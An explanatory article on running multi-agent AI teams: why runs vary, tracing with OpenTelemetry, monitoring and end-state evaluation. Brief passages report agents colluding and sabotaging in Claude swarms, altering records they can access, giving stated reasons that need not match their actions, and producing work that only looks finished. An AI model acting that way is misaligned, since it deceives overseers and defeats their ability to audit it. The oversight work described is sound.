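# Tracing, evaluating and overseeing teams of AI agents in deployment

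## What an agent team is and why its runs differ

An agent team is a group of AI agents that work together on one job. Companies use them to research questions on the web, write software and, more recently, prove theorems. Each agent is a language model with access to tools such as a search engine or a file editor. A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats this until it marks its task as done. Everything it reads and writes must fit into its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once.

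Usually one agent, the lead agent or orchestrator, plans the job, hands out parts of it and combines the results. The agents it starts are its subagents. Each has its own context window and little information about the job beyond its brief, the written task description from the lead agent. A run is one complete execution of the system, including all its agents, on one request. Two runs on the same request can differ in the number of subagents, what they search for and the answer the user gets, which makes the system hard to operate and judge.

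### One request through Anthropic's Research system

The founding practical account of agent teams is Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 13, 2025). It describes Research, a feature of the Claude assistant that searches the web and a user's connected documents. One of its examples is a request about companies that build AI agents.

The lead agent receives the request, plans an approach and saves the plan to an external memory. Without the saved copy, it could lose the plan on a long job, because the system cut off anything beyond the context window's 200,000 tokens. The lead agent then divides the question and writes a brief for each subagent. Each brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task. Three to five subagents start in parallel, and each calls three or more tools at once. Rules in the lead agent's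 prompt match the effort to the question: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research.

A subagent searches, reads the results, considers what is still missing and searches again. It returns a condensed finding (here a list of companies), and most of what it read stays in its own context window. The lead agent merges the lists and either starts another round or stops. A separate citation agent then matches the claims in the report to places in the sources, and the user receives the report.

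Simon Willison's blog post *Anthropic* (2025), which quotes the account at length, describes those separate context windows as the main benefit because they let the system process far more text than one agent could hold. The design also had a bottleneck because the lead agent waited for a whole set of subagents to finish, so a single slow search could hold up the entire run. The lead agent could not redirect subagents partway through, and the subagents could not coordinate with each other.

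A team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. One question asked for all board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answer by dividing the companies among its agents, while the single agent searched sequentially and failed. The 90.2% is a relative gain on a private test of 2025 models, and Anthropic did not give the underlying scores.

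Part of that gain came from using more tokens. Anthropic reported that a single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. The comparison therefore does not separate the benefit of dividing the work from the benefit of a larger token budget.

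Anthropic's engineers expected to eventually stop making the lead agent wait for its subagents. They warned that running subagents asynchronously would make it harder to coordinate results, keep shared state consistent and contain errors. Newer designs have moved toward asynchronous operation. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes agent teams in Anthropic's coding tool whose members work in parallel and coordinate with one another. According to the software vendor Arcade, Claude Fable 5, a June 2026 model, can start several layers of subagents. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* documentation lists a context window of a million tokens.

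The largest example so far is a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reports that one lead agent directed 999 helpers, and that the agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a common database. In a team like that, much of the information agents exchange does not have to enter the lead agent's context window.

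### Why the same request gives different runs

Some of the variation is deliberate. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely token. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, and researchers have often relied on this to make outputs repeatable. Developers can no longer set the temperature to 0 on some leading models. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 accept only the default temperature, and according to AWS, Claude Fable 5 accepts only 1.0.

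Even temperature 0 would not make runs identical. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, traced the reason to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they are added can change the total. In BF16, a 16-bit format common for language models, adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 before adding 1 gives about 1.008, because the two small numbers together are just large enough to round the total up. If the 1 is added earlier, each small number is rounded away and the total is exactly 1. A model's output depends on many such sums, so rounding can change which of two nearly tied candidate tokens ranks first. In one of the paper's examples, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% under one configuration, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% under another.

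Yuan and colleagues tested twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size (the number of requests that a server handles together). At temperature 0, the accuracy of one small reasoning model on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve. With 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation fell to zero. The person who sends a request controls none of these settings. The company Thinking Machines, in a September 2025 paper that Willison (2025) quotes, argues that batch size is the main cause of such variation in practice because it changes with the load on the server, which means that other people's requests can change an answer.

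Runs also differ because the material that agents read changes. *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training a small research agent, compared the results of sending 100 queries to Google twice. When the two searches were close together, on average 7.67 of the top ten results were the same and 5.64 had the same rank. When they were a week apart, the averages were 6.01 and 2.93. The drift is larger over months. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) tracked which web pages three AI search engines cited over 90 days, and compared pages within the same website. Within a two-week window, 63 to 67% of the variation in citations was repeatable. Between windows ten weeks apart, the shared variation was 14% for ChatGPT, 29% for Gemini and zero for Perplexity.

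Tool errors, retry policies and timeouts also make results inconsistent, according to *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025). *TaxoBench* (2026), which tests how well models find and organize material, shows how much all these causes add to the variation. When the input was fixed, the scores of 12 models had standard deviations of at most about two percentage points over three runs. Scores varied more when the systems had to retrieve the material themselves.

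Runs can also differ because subagents working in parallel finish in different orders, depending on network delays and how long their searches take. If the lead agent reads each result as it comes in, the early ones influence what it asks for next. Anthropic's 2025 design limited this effect by making the lead agent wait for all the results. Where agents pick tasks from a shared list, timing can also determine which agent takes which task.

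Most of these differences start tiny but grow, because a model computes each token from everything before it, so one changed word changes the probabilities of all later ones. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of 500 software problems. Runs on the same problem typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. Setting the temperature to 0 only delayed the divergence. For one model, the median point of divergence moved from token 5 to token 56.

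In one pair of their runs, for example, both at temperature 0, the agent had to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a framework for building websites. The first 93 tokens of its reasoning were identical in both runs. In the first run, it continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and searched a single file. In the second, it continued with "Let me check the Django source code" and searched a whole directory. The agent in the first run inserted its code in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax, while the agent in the second saw more of the code and solved the task.

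The search plan may be the most important choice a research agent makes. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) asked a deployed agent that answers from product documentation 739 questions, ten times each. The agent retrieved the right page in at least one run for 69.4% of the questions, but in all ten runs for only 50.9%. Where two runs gave different answers, they looked for the first step at which the runs had acted differently. That step was in retrieval for 43.9% of these pairs, and for 20.1% it was the number of parallel searches in the opening round. The system was a single agent, and the exact shares depend on similarity thresholds they set. But a lead agent makes a similar choice when it decides how many subagents to use, and each subagent then makes further choices of its own.

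Runs of the same task can produce very different results. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's Deep Research the same open-ended cybersecurity question ten times. Two reports typically shared about one in eight of the names that appeared in either, and about one in a hundred of the web addresses. This was one prompt on one system, and different addresses can support the same claim. Large differences can also occur without a changing web. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate office software, the testers reset the environment to an identical state before every run, and one agent's scores on one task still ranged from 0 to 0.679.

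However, *Ask Again* (2026), a study of AI search engines, found that the visible search queries and sources accounted for little of the variation between answers. Even when ChatGPT answers shared the same query and cited domains, their average similarity was only 0.82, on a measure where 1 means identical ranked lists. Stability depended mostly on the prompt, and hardly at all on the topic, engine or country.

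Runs that take different steps can still reach similar results. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked on scientific prediction problems. Improvements from routine engineering were very similar from run to run, while those that depended on a new insight varied more. Operators can therefore expect the steps to differ nearly every time, and the outcome to differ most when a job is open-ended or depends on one good idea.

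One agent's failure matters more in a team because the lead agent often needs every subagent's result. If five subagents each have an independent 90% chance of finding what they were assigned to find, all five succeed in only 59% of runs.

### Emergent behavior and the missing answer

Anthropic's engineers wrote in 2025 that their Research system had emergent behaviors. Emergent behavior is team behavior that nobody programmed and that arises from how the agents interact. In an early version of Research, the lead agent wrote briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Each subagent did something its brief allowed, so the duplication was a property of the three together and can be explained without assuming the group had a hidden intention.

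More serious outcomes can arise in the same way. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks of individual agents might compound into results that nobody wants. The company also found collusion and sabotage in its experiments with swarms of Claude agents, so emergent outcomes are not necessarily innocent. Whether a particular agent aimed at an outcome is a separate question, which has to be judged from what that agent read, wrote and did.

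People who run an agent team often first learn of a failure from a user's complaint. Users told Anthropic that Research was "not finding obvious information", and the engineers could not see why. Suppose that the list of companies that build AI agents lacks a famous one. The lead agent may never have assigned that part of the market to anyone. A subagent may have searched with the wrong words, relied on poor sources or received an error from a tool. It may also have found the company but left it out of its summary, or the lead agent may have dropped the name while merging the lists. In each case, the user sees the same incomplete list. Sending the request again may not help, since the new run might include the company and leave the old failure unexplained. Anthropic's engineers could diagnose such failures systematically once they added tracing, which records the steps that the agents take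 during a run.

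## Recording what every agent did

Tracing is older than AI agents. When someone loads a page on a large website, dozens of programs on different machines may each do part of the work, and each program's log covers only its part. Google's 2010 report on Dapper, its tracing system, describes a way to connect these logs. Each request gets an identifier, and every program that works on the request attaches that identifier to its records. Engineers can then gather all the records of one request and see how long each part took. People who run an agent team can use the same method, though they usually also want to know why an agent did something.

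### Spans and parent links

A trace consists of spans, each of which records one timed piece of work, such as a model call, a tool call or a subagent's whole job. A span has a name, a start and end time, a status that shows whether the work ended in an error, and a set of attributes, which are named values such as the model or the number of tokens. It also has a unique span identifier and a trace identifier shared by every span in the run. Every span except the first has a parent identifier too, which is the span identifier of the work that started it. Software can follow the parent identifiers to arrange the spans into a tree with the user's request at the root.

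This works only if the software passes the identifiers along with each task. When the lead agent starts a subagent, the lead agent's software sends the trace identifier and the identifier of the current span. The subagent's software copies the trace identifier into all of its own spans and records the lead agent's span as their parent. When the subagent calls a search tool, its software passes identifiers on in the same way. Over the web, they are usually sent in a header called `traceparent`, which follows a World Wide Web Consortium standard. The language model is not involved and does not need to see the identifiers.

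### A run with three missing names

Suppose a user asks which companies build AI agents for customer service, software development and health care. The answer arrives after 130 seconds, and the user complains that it leaves out the best-known company in each field. The table shows an invented trace of that run. To keep the table short, each subagent's row includes the tokens from its model calls.

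| Span | Parent | Seconds | Tokens | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L: lead agent | none | 0–130 | 126,800 | No error |
| L1: model call | L | 0–12 | 4,300 | Three briefs, one for each field |
| A: subagent, customer service | L | 12–52 | 21,000 | Returns 3 companies |
| A1: search | A | 15–17 | | A 14-word query; 2 results |
| A2: open page | A | 22–25 | | Result 1 |
| A3: search | A | 31–33 | | The same query plus "2026"; 1 result |
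| A4: open page | A | 39–42 | | The only result |
| B: subagent, software development | L | 12–71 | 58,000 | Returns 9 companies |
| B1: search | B | 15–17 | | "AI coding agent companies"; 10 results |
| B2: open page | B | 22–26 | | Result 1, a marketing blog's "top 10" |
| B3: open page | B | 34–37 | | Result 2, a similar list |
| B4: open page | B | 46–49 | | Result 3, a similar list |
| C: subagent, health care | L | 12–112 | 34,000 | Returns 4 companies |
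| C1: search | C | 16–18 | | "health care AI agent companies"; 10 results |
| C2: open page | C | 24–54 | | Result 1, a trade directory; timeout |
| C3: open page | C | 56–86 | | The same directory; timeout |
| C4: open page | C | 93–96 | | Result 2, a news article |
| L2: model call | L | 112–130 | 9,500 | Merges the 16 names into an answer |

An engineer can work backward from the answer. It contains all 16 names that the subagents returned, so the lead agent dropped none while merging. The briefs in L1 cover all three fields, so the lead agent also assigned every field. The subagents therefore omitted the missing companies.

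Subagent A's first query was too narrow. It was 14 words long and matched only two pages, neither of which mentioned the missing company. Its second query was even narrower. Anthropic found that its own agents also often defaulted to long, specific queries that returned few results, so it changed their prompts to make them start with short, broad ones.

B's query was fine, but B chose its sources poorly. The seventh of the ten results was a university's survey of the market, and its preview text included the missing company's name. B instead opened the top three results, which were all lists written to attract search traffic.

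C searched well and picked a good source, but the directory did not load. After two attempts of 30 seconds each, C used a news article instead and did not mention the failure in its summary. The run was slow because the lead agent waited another 41 seconds for C after B had finished.

Of these problems, an ordinary error monitor would catch only the timeouts, because every span under A and B ended normally. Honeycomb, a company that sells monitoring software, recommends in its documentation that the error status of a failed tool call be copied to its parent span. Doing so would make C easy to find, but it would also flag a subagent whose second attempt succeeded.

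The token column can also be misread, because the lead agent's 126,800 already includes the rows below it. Adding up the whole column gives 253,600, twice the real figure.

### What to store

The diagnosis above required the exact text of A's query and B's search results. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a review of 90 studies of agent logs, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) apply a similar standard when comparing systems. They count a system as recording inputs and results only if it keeps the actual prompts, responses, tool arguments and returned data, not just timestamps and status codes.

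The log has to record each brief word for word, because a small difference in wording can matter. An entry such as "lead agent asked for research on the semiconductor shortage" could describe a careful page of instructions or the few vague words that led Anthropic's subagents to duplicate each other's work.

An engineer also needs the versions of the prompt, the model and the tools. The model name in the request may not identify the version, because a provider can point a general name such as `gpt-4` to one dated version and later to another. A tool's version should include the description the agent reads. Anthropic had an agent test a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrite its description, and later agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. If the log records only the tool's name, runs before and after such a change appear to use the same tool.

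The record should include tool results as the agent saw them. Repeating B's search a week later would probably return a different list. The software around an agent may also shorten a long page before the model receives it. An engineer who later opens the full page could blame the agent for overlooking something that was never in its context window.

The record should also cover the files that agents read and write. Anthropic recommends that subagents save long outputs, such as code or reports, to an external store and send the lead agent only a reference, so that details do not get lost in retelling. The messages in the trace then contain a file's location but not its text, so if another agent overwrites the file, nobody can tell what the lead agent read. The system can avoid this by saving a copy of the file, or at least a fingerprint computed from its content, every time an agent reads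 or writes it.

Each retry should have its own span, or C's two timeouts would look like one slow page. The record should also include why each model call stopped, because a list of companies cut off by the model's output limit can look complete.

Oversight also requires a record of what each agent had permission to do when it acted, which debugging rarely needs. Wang, Sun and colleagues count these permissions as a separate kind of information. Knowing an agent's identity is not enough to establish them, since they may have changed after it acted.

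### OpenTelemetry's conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides a common format for traces and "semantic conventions", which are agreed names for what the traces contain. Without shared names, one program may record a model under `model` and another under `llm_name`, so a search for either name misses the other program's data. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, points out that traditional tracing had spans for web requests and database queries but none for invoking an agent.

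The conventions for generative AI fill that gap. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows them applied to VS Code Copilot, a coding assistant. The top span is `invoke_agent`, and below it are a `chat` span for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. In the invented run, L, A, B and C would be `invoke_agent` spans, L1 and L2 would be `chat` spans, and the twelve searches and page visits would be `execute_tool` spans. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also distinguishes agents that run in the same process as their caller (`INTERNAL`) from those that usually run elsewhere (`CLIENT`).

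| Attribute | Meaning | When to record it |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | Kind of work, such as `invoke_agent` | Always |
| `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | Which agent, and which version of it | When available |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | The session that the work belongs to | When available |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | The model that the software asked for | When available |
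| `gen_ai.response.model` | The model that answered | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Tokens read and written | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | Why the model stopped | Recommended |
| `error.type` | Kind of error, such as `timeout` | After an error |
| `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.input.messages` | The agent's instructions and the messages it received | Only if the operator opts in |

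The last row matters most for diagnosis. By default, the software records no prompts or tool arguments, because they can contain sensitive data. The trace would then include C's timeouts but not A's query or B's search results. An engineer could fix the tool failure but could not tell a bad query from a poor choice of source.

The names are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. Their official status is "Development", and as of August 21 the new repository had no official release. Programs that follow version 1.36 or earlier should keep using the old names unless the operator switches them over, so two agents in one team can record the same fact under different names. *Day 29｜展望* (Fngi, 2026) warns that if an update renames an attribute, a dashboard that filters by the old name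 can lose part of its data without showing an error.

Token counts may not be comparable even when they are recorded under the same name. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, advises developers to normalize the counts before comparing costs, because they do not all mean the same thing. Cached input is one thing to check, since the conventions have separate fields for tokens that the provider reads from a cache.

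Adoption has moved ahead of the standard. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic added OpenTelemetry trace export to its developer platform as a public beta in October 2026. Support varies among coding tools. OpenTelemetry lists Copilot as exporting full traces, Claude Code as having them in beta, and OpenAI's Codex as exporting log events and metrics. For other frameworks, someone has to write the code that produces the spans. *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (OpenTelemetry, 2026) describes giving much of that work to a team of agents, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

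### AgentTrace's three kinds of record

OpenTelemetry's conventions name the parts of a run. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) proposes sorting the records into three types by the kind of question they help answer. Operational records show which function the agent's program ran, with what arguments, for how long and with what result. Cognitive records cover the exchange with the language model, including prompts, responses and any plan or reasoning that the model wrote out. Contextual records cover contact with the outside world, such as web requests, database queries and file access. All three carry the same trace identifier, so an engineer can follow a plan to the function call that came next and the web request that the call caused.

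AgentTrace is a Python package that wraps the agent's functions. When the program calls a function, the wrapper records the start and a summary of the arguments, then runs the original function. If the function succeeds, the wrapper records the duration and a summary of the result. If it fails, the wrapper records the error and passes it on, so the program reacts as it would have without tracing. For contextual records, AgentTrace uses existing OpenTelemetry code that modifies common web and database libraries while the program runs.

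The paper reports no tests of any of this. It describes the overhead as low because a successful call usually produces two records and the records are exported in batches, but it gives no measurements. It also reports no experiment in which the records helped anyone find a fault. The three categories are a sensible checklist, but whether they speed up diagnosis is an open question.

AgentTrace stores mostly summaries and excerpts, and a summary of B's search might well leave out the seventh result, which explains the failure. The wrapper also removes any marked reasoning section from a model's response, logging the section and returning only the answer. In a team where the next agent would have read that reasoning, turning on tracing would change that agent's input.

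A wrapper also records only what passes through it. If an agent runs a command that starts another program, the wrapper can record the command but not necessarily what the other program does. AlSayyad and colleagues discuss AgentSight, a system that collects events from the operating system and matches them to the agent's prompts. They object that such methods reveal little about the agent's intent. That is a fair objection for debugging, but when checking whether an agent did something forbidden, it helps that a record made outside the agent's own program is harder for the agent to avoid or alter.

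### Monitoring without reading conversations

The text that makes a trace useful is also what users have most reason to keep private. Anthropic traced its Research agents and also monitored their decision patterns and the structure of their interactions, but not the contents of individual conversations. Anthropic says this monitoring helped it find root causes, unexpected behaviors and common failures. It did not list what it measured or say how much text its traces keep.

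A trace without any text still records how many subagents the lead agent started, which tools they called and in what order, how often they repeated a call, and how each agent stopped. Some failures are easy to recognize from this without reading the agents' conversations. Early versions of Research sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question or kept searching for sources that did not exist. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that flood each other with messages, and agents that keep delegating a task until they reach a depth limit or run out of time.

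Other failures look normal. In Anthropic's semiconductor example, two of three subagents did the same work, but each may have run an ordinary number of searches. From the counts alone, the work would seem sensibly divided. Wang, Pei and colleagues also list stopping too early as a common failure, and a run that stops too early can look like an easy job done quickly. In the invented run, subagent A would look like the best of the three if the text were missing, because it was the fastest, used the fewest tokens and had no errors.

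The same gap affects oversight. When an agent emails a confidential file to the wrong person, the trace records one ordinary tool call, with the same structure as if the file had gone to the right person.

An operator can narrow the gap by computing facts from the text and then deleting the text. Software could check whether two subagents opened the same page, or count the results of each search, which would have exposed A. Anthropic's account includes a chart of the most common uses of Research, led by software development at 10%, so some statistics about content reach its staff. But such measures catch only the failures that somebody thought of beforehand. A person or another model has to read the run to find the rest. Wang recommends writing the rules before turning on content capture, including which systems may record full text, how long they keep it and who can retrieve it.

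### How records go wrong

A missing parent link is easy to overlook because nothing in the trace looks broken. If a subagent runs in a separate process and the identifiers do not reach it, its software starts a new trace. The lead agent's trace then has an unexplained pause, and the subagent's cost appears under a request that no user made. Honeycomb requires the conversation identifier on every span, so an engineer can regroup the spans, but the identifier does not show which agent started which. Honeycomb also recommends giving each agent a unique name, because the regrouped spans would be hard to tell apart if A, B and C were all called "researcher".

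Even an intact tree shows only which agent started which piece of work. Agents can also influence one another through shared files and notes, as in the team of 1,000 that worked from a common database. If one agent writes a wrong note and another acts on it an hour later, the tree may contain no link between them. To capture that link, the system has to record which version of which note each agent read.

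Storage systems often cut off prompts and tool results at a fixed length, which can lead to a wrong diagnosis. If the record of B1 ended after the fifth result, for example, an engineer would conclude that the search had not found the missing company and would rewrite the instructions on queries, when the problem was B's choice of source. Recording the original length would at least show that something is missing.

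Sampling can also lose all record of a rare failure. Storing every run is expensive, so operators often keep a random share. Suppose a system handles 10,000 runs a day, one in 2,000 fails in a particular way, and the operator keeps 1% of all runs. About five of these failures happen each day, and the chance of keeping at least one is about 5%. After 20 days and about 100 failures, there is still a 37% chance that the archive contains none.

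Choosing more carefully which runs to keep helps only partly. OpenTelemetry lists five attributes that software should set at the start of a span because they can matter for sampling: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. None of them shows how the run will end. An operator can instead wait until each run ends and keep every one with an error, but this would still lose a run whose only fault was A's query or B's choice of source. It is safer to keep every run for as long as complaints usually take to arrive, and sample only after that. Engineers can test this by deliberately causing a failure and looking for it in the archive.

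Agents can also damage records they can access, and the records of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had gaps and alterations.

A model's written reasoning raises a harder problem, because even a complete and accurate copy of it can mislead. It often helps, and if C had written "the directory is down, so I will use the news article", an engineer would have found the cause in seconds. But the reasoning is itself an output of the model, and some of what determines an action never appears in it. In Bjarnason and colleagues' two Django runs, each agent did what it had written it would do, but neither transcript shows what made their reasoning diverge, which was most likely a rounding difference.

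A stated reason can also be wrong. Suppose B wrote "this looks like the most authoritative list" before opening the first result. B may have judged the source, or it may open whatever comes first and write a sentence like that every time. One transcript cannot show which, but an engineer could rerun the step several times with the search results in reverse order. If B usually opens the new first result and calls it the most authoritative, the position explains the choice better than the stated reason does. The same caution applies when an agent gives a harmless reason for a harmful action. The trace is good evidence that the agent wrote the reason and took the action, but much weaker evidence that the reason led to the action.

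## Checking the end state over repeated trials

An agent's account of its work can be wrong, so a test of whether a job succeeded should examine the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the parts of such a test. A task is a single test with set inputs and success criteria, and each attempt at it is a trial. A grader is logic that scores some aspect of a trial. The outcome, or end state, is what is true in the environment when the trial ends. If a booking agent writes "Your flight has been booked", the end state is whether the airline's database contains the reservation.

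### Why prescribed steps fail valid runs

A test that requires an agent to make tool calls in a fixed order can fail an agent that gets the right result. Suppose a test expects a booking agent to look up the customer, read the fare rules, search for flights and make the booking. It would fail an agent that read the fare rules first, even though the customer would get the same seat. Anthropic found such tests too brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not expect. When five subagents work in parallel, they can finish in 120 different orders, and a test written around one order would fail the other 119.

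To check the end state, testers put the environment into a known starting state, let the agent work, and compare the result with the state the task calls for, regardless of the steps the agent took. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer service agents this way. In one task, a simulated shopper wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If the store allows only the return or the exchange, the shopper prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know how much each would save. The agent passes if the return of the bottle is the only change to the store's database and the agent's messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. It can look things up in any order and word its replies freely.

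Checking the end state also catches work that only looks finished. In one *STAGE-Claw* (2026) case, an agent had to write a briefing on competitors and add entries to a calendar and a notes app. The briefing was good, but the agent wrote the calendar and notes entries to ordinary files. The files described the right actions, but the trial failed because neither app contained the entries.

A research team's end state is mostly text, and code can check only part of it. For the run that missed three well-known companies, code could search the answer for their names. A person or a language model has to judge whether the answer weighs its sources sensibly.

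### Milestone checks for long jobs

When a team of agents works for hours on a job, such as moving 1,200 customer records into a new database, a single check at the end gives little information about what went wrong. Anthropic recommends evaluating complex workflows at checkpoints where particular changes of state should have happened.

| Milestone | Check | Must come after |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | A test restore of the backup gives 1,200 records | |
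| Tables | The new database has the required tables and columns | |
| Copy | All 1,200 records in the new database match the old ones | Backup, Tables |
| Switch | The company's website reads and writes records in the new database | Copy |

The table sets an order only where it matters. One subagent can prepare the tables while another makes the backup, but no subagent should copy records before both are ready. *ToolSandbox* (2024), a test of tool use, arranges its milestones in the same kind of graph.

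Milestones can easily reintroduce prescribed steps. *CURA* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer, includes a prompt instructing the planning agent to describe each milestone as a state of the world and leave the method to the agent that does the work. *DynaRev* (2026) adds a useful rule for web agents, that a milestone such as reaching the search stage should count even if the search finds nothing. Otherwise, an agent could reach that stage and still miss the milestone because the product doesn't exist.

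Milestone checks have to run during the job, because later work can erase the evidence. An agent might delete the backup once the website works. In a team, a check can also fail only because another agent is halfway through a change. Repeating a failed check after a short wait avoids most of these false alarms.

Milestones also allow partial credit. As Anthropic points out, a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund has done better than one that fails immediately. But a team that reaches three of the four milestones above still leaves the company with a website running on the old database. Testers should therefore report the share of fully completed jobs separately from any partial score.

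### The chance of succeeding every time

Because runs differ, one successful trial shows only that the agent can succeed. If each trial of a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all k trials succeed is p^k. Yao and colleagues introduced this measure as pass^k. The chance that at least one trial succeeds, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k, because (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k fail.

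At 75% per trial, three successes in a row have a chance of 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%. The two measures start at the same value and move apart quickly:

| Number of trials (k) | At least one succeeds (pass@k) | All succeed (pass^k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 98% | 42% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 24% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 6% |

The right measure depends on the consequences of a failure. If agents are looking for a mathematical proof and a computer can check each attempt, one success is enough, so pass@k is the relevant measure. If an agent handles refunds, pass^k is a better measure, because a failed attempt may already have sent money to the wrong person and the customer cannot pick the best of ten attempts.

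Testers do not know p, so they have to estimate these measures from n trials with c successes. Raising c/n to the power k gives a figure for pass^k that is too high on average. Yao and colleagues instead calculate the chance that k trials, drawn at random from the n without putting any back, are all successes. With 6 successes in 8 trials and k = 3, this is 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6, or about 36%, while (6/8)³ would give 42%. The general formulas, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, are:

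pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

For a set of tasks, testers calculate each measure task by task and then take the average. They cannot calculate these measures from the overall success rate alone. Suppose an agent succeeds in 75% of all trials. If it has a 75% chance of success on every task, pass^3 is 42%. If it always solves three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest, pass^3 is 75%, and retrying does not help. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) criticizes tests that report only single attempts because such tests cannot distinguish between these agents.

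*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 507 simulated business tasks, running each task 20 times and resetting the environment before every trial. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of trials and solved 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would have solved almost none of them all 20 times. Its failures were therefore concentrated in particular tasks, which engineers can examine one by one. The smaller model Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time, so its failures were spread much more widely.

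Even 20 successes in 20 trials don't prove that an agent is reliable, because an agent that fails one time in ten has a 12% chance of passing all 20.

### How many trials a comparison needs

Anthropic's engineers began testing Research with about 20 queries. They said that early changes often have large effects, and that a prompt edit might raise the success rate from 30% to 80%. On 20 queries, that would be 6 passes before the edit and 16 after it. Fisher's exact test keeps the total of 22 passes fixed and divides them at random between the two versions. If the edit made no difference, the chance of a gap at least this large would be about 0.004, or roughly one in 275.

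Fisher's test treats the two sets of results as independent, although both versions answered the same queries. A paired test, which uses only the queries whose result changed, is more appropriate. Even in the least favorable case, where 14 queries improved and 4 got worse, its p-value is about 0.03, so a change this large is clear with either test.

Small improvements are much harder to detect. Suppose the old version succeeds 80% of the time and the new one 85%. The engineers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The standard formula for the number of trials per version is:

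n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 900

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The middle bracket adds the variances of a single trial of each version, and the last term is the square of the difference. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that does this calculation. The same formula gives these approximate sizes:

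| Success rates of the two versions | Independent trials per version |
|---|---|
| 30% and 80% | 12 |
| 60% and 80% | 80 |
| 80% and 90% | 200 |
| 80% and 85% | 900 |
| 80% and 82% | 6,000 |

The formula is rough for very small samples, so 20 trials are safer than 12 for the first row. But 20 trials are nearly useless for distinguishing 80% from 85%, because the better version would score lower than the worse one about a quarter of the time. Testing many edits also raises the risk of a false positive. If ten edits do nothing, the chance that at least one appears to make a significant difference can reach 40% unless engineers correct for the number of comparisons.

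The 900 trials also have to be independent. Running 20 tasks 45 times each gives far less information about how the system will do on other tasks than 900 independent trials would. Miller (2024) explains why in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* by splitting the variance of an average score into variance from differences in difficulty between tasks and variance from differences between trials of the same task. Adding tasks reduces both, but running more trials per task reduces only the second.

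In one of Miller's examples, success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The variance between tasks is then 1/12, and the average variance between trials of one task is 1/6. With n tasks and K trials of each, the variance of the average score is (1/12 + 1/(6K)) / n. Its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one:

| Design | Total trials | Standard error |
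|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, once each | 20 | 11.2 percentage points |
| 20 tasks, 45 times each | 900 | 6.6 percentage points |
| 900 tasks, once each | 900 | 1.7 percentage points |

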